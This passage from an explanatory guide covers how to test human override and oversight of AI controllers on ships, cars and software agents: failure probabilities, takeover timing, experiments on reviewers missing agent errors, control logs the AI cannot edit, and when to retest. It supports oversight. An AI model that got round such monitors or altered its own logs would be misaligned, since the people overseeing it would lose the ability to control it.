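IEC 61508, the international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics, sorts these probabilities into four *safety integrity levels* (SIL). The bands below come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024). The last column applies Jose's formula to the upper limit of each band.

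| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 |

The example circuit falls in the SIL 1 band if tested yearly and in SIL 2 if tested monthly. A supplier needs more than this number to claim a level, including evidence about how it designed the circuit. As the table shows, demonstrating the higher levels by testing could mean stopping a ship 30,000 times, which is impractical, so engineers calculate them from the failure rates of components.

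The formula suits a stop that people rarely need. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, limits it to stops needed at most once a year and no more than twice as often as they are tested. For a warehouse robot that staff stop every day, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead.

#### Tests that miss part of the circuit

A test helps only with the faults it can find. HSE gives the example of a valve with 0.016 dangerous faults a year and a full test every four years, for an average probability of failure of 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which can find 0.009 of those 0.016 faults, lowers this to 0.015. Running the partial test every hour wouldn't lower the probability much further, because the faults it can't find contribute 0.014.

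A test that checks only whether the stop signal leaves the operator's desk can miss faults in the equipment that acts on the signal. It would have missed the worn relays in the Salem reactor's trip breakers. A full test has to trigger the physical action, such as cutting the power or moving a rudder.

Duplicating parts helps less than one might expect, because one cause can disable both copies. The 61508 Association calculates the probability of failure for a shutdown system with three pressure sensors, duplicate control electronics and two valves, all tested once a year. The result is about 0.0013. The valves account for about 80% of that, and the electronics for almost none. The calculation assumes that 10% of valve faults affect both valves. Without those shared faults, the valves' contribution would fall from about 0.001 to 0.0001. When the association assumes more shared faults among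 the sensors and imperfect tests, the total rises to 0.0034.

#### Software does not wear out between tests

More frequent tests do not make software more reliable in this way. A mistake in the priority multiplexer is there from the first day and stays until somebody corrects it. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* therefore treats the average probability of failure as mainly a hardware measure, and suggests modelling software that acts on demand as having a constant probability of failure each time. The buyer should ask how often staff will test the stop relay and how many independent trials the multiplexer has passed in its present version.

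### Why the operators need tests of their own

Suppose the centre tests its stop circuit monthly, so the circuit fails 0.37% of the time, but the operator responds too late in one in ten emergencies. The override then fails in about 10.3% of emergencies. Perfect hardware would reduce this only to 10%.

McDermid adds that an operator needs willingness as well as time, knowledge and skill, since people may hesitate to override technology they have learned to trust. Testing a technician who knows that the test begins at 14:00 provides no evidence of that willingness. Tests should involve the people who will do the job, during the hours they will work.

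The tester should time several stages of each takeover. In 2017, the British driverless car project VENTURER measured how long drivers took to re-engage with the controls and, separately, how long they took to return to their normal standard of driving, according to Robohub's *VENTURER driverless car project publishes results of first trials* (2017). An operator who takes the rudder within five seconds but then turns the wrong way has still failed the test.

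#### Judge the slowest response

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites work by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over in non-critical situations, with a long tail of slow responses. Eriksson and Stanton argue for reporting the whole distribution. A buyer should also be wary of relying on another company's average. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports that the mean ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers.

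After 59 independent takeovers, the buyer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of takeovers under the same conditions will be no slower than the slowest one observed. If the ship's operator has 45 seconds to take over and the slowest takeover took 52, the design has not passed, even if the average was 20.

Getting 59 independent takeovers is difficult. A centre with four operators would mostly learn about those four, and at one surprise test per operator per month, it would need 15 months. Daily tests would be faster, but the operators would soon expect them.

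#### People who expect a failure

Participants in experiments usually know that something will go wrong. In the simulator study *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the researchers briefed drivers on the system's limits, then gave each one nine takeovers. Every request came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began. This is a reasonable way to compare time budgets, but it measures how people respond when they expect a request soon, and a ship's operator may go months without one.

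The best remedy is to hide test events in ordinary work and keep them rare. For fairness and safety, operators should know that surprise tests happen, but not when. Each operator's first response deserves particular attention because it is the only one that earlier tests have not influenced.

### Experiments on human oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways human oversight can work. The human can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. A takeover test covers only the first. To test the second, evaluators must plant errors and count both the errors people miss and the correct decisions they wrongly override. The third also requires comparing the human and AI's joint performance with that of each alone.

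In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 people supervising a programming agent detected its errors. Each participant had six tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

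A questionnaire about operators' confidence is therefore poor evidence that they are in control. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish successes from failures either, and eye movements did not do so reliably. Time spent was more informative. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed more defects than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Buyers who test an approval system on their most skilled staff will probably overestimate how well the others will do.

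The order of the tasks also mattered. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a failure the checks had exposed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, planting several errors close together will make reviewers look far more careful than they are, so planted errors should follow long stretches of correct work.

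A better interface may not help operators catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that uses websites on people's behalf. In their first study, participants asked it how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though a human could follow and correct the agent. The researchers later designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. A supplier who advertises faster reviews should have to show how many errors reviewers catch.

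The methods used in these experiments carry over to ships and cars, but the percentages do not, because the experiments were small and involved desk work. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast such experiments with checklists, which are inexpensive but can approve oversight that does not work. For example, the item "there is a stop button" does not show whether anyone will press it in time. They suggest combining the two, using experiments where a checklist is inconclusive. For an override that protects lives, the buyer should use the checklist to reject bad systems early and require an experiment before accepting any system.

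### Records of who was in control

After an accident, an investigator needs to know who or what was steering at each moment. An entry that says "Ben in control" is not enough, as this invented extract shows:

| Time | AI controller's order | Ben's order | Order at the rudder | Recorded holder of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:04:10 | 5° right | None | 5° right | AI controller |
| 18:04:13 | 5° right | 20° left | 20° left | Ben |
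| 18:04:21 | 5° right | None, pausing to look | **5° right** | Ben |

At 18:04:21 the system lists Ben as the holder, but the rudder is following the AI controller. Someone reading a log with only the last column would blame Ben. The system should therefore record every order from every source, including the ones it discards, and separately measure what the rudder does.

The investigator also needs a record of each claim, refusal, confirmation and release, with every name tied to a personal account. The log should include the alerts and control status shown on the operator's screen, the state of the link, and the software's versions and settings. All the clocks have to agree. If the shore clock runs three seconds slow, a stop command that Ben sent too late can look as if he sent it in time. The AI controller should not be able to edit or delete anything in the log.

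Car regulators are introducing similar records. According to GlobalAutoRegs, April 2026 guidance on data storage for automated driving calls for time-stamped entries when the automation switches on or off and when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. A correction to the draft UN regulation, also listed there, would require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after. If a crash came at the end of a ten-second request for a driver to take over, the images would miss the first three seconds of the request, and an investigator would have to rely on the time-stamped entries for that period.

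The buyer can also test the log. After each acceptance test, someone who was not there should read the log and state who or what had control at ten randomly chosen moments. The log fails if the reader gets any of them wrong or cannot tell.

### When to test again

A passed test applies only to the system and staff tested. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat tests of oversight, and whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new test. After such a change, it helps to ask which of the six tests here it could affect.

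| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the AI model | Ranking, takeover without warning, heavy load |
| More nodes per operator | Takeover without warning, simultaneous claims, heavy load |
| New satellite supplier or network equipment | Command path, lost link, heavy load |
| New timeout, rank or override threshold | Ranking, lost link, simultaneous claims |
| New desk or screen layout | Command path, takeover without warning |
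| New operators, or many months without a real takeover | Takeover without warning |
| Replaced relay, switch or wiring | Command path, and a full test of the stop circuit |

The override needs to be retested whenever the model changes, even if the new model is better than the old one. The new model may fail in ways that the operators do not recognise, and if it fails less often, they get less practice at taking over. It may also use more processing power and slow down the operator's commands. The supplier of a software agent might change the model every few weeks without telling anyone, so the contract should require notice and let the buyer keep the old version until the tests are complete.

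Repeating hundreds of trials for every update is realistic only if most of them are automated. A script can run the ranking and load tests overnight, but surprise takeover tests take up operators' time, and operators start to expect them if they are repeated too often. If the stop circuit is independent and a new model cannot affect it, its earlier test results remain valid and those tests don't need to be repeated.

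Adding nodes requires testing even though no software changes, because waits grow much faster than the number of requests, as in the robotaxi example. A centre that wants to go from three ships per operator to four should first try this with an extra operator on duty, who can take the fourth ship if the surprise tests go badly.
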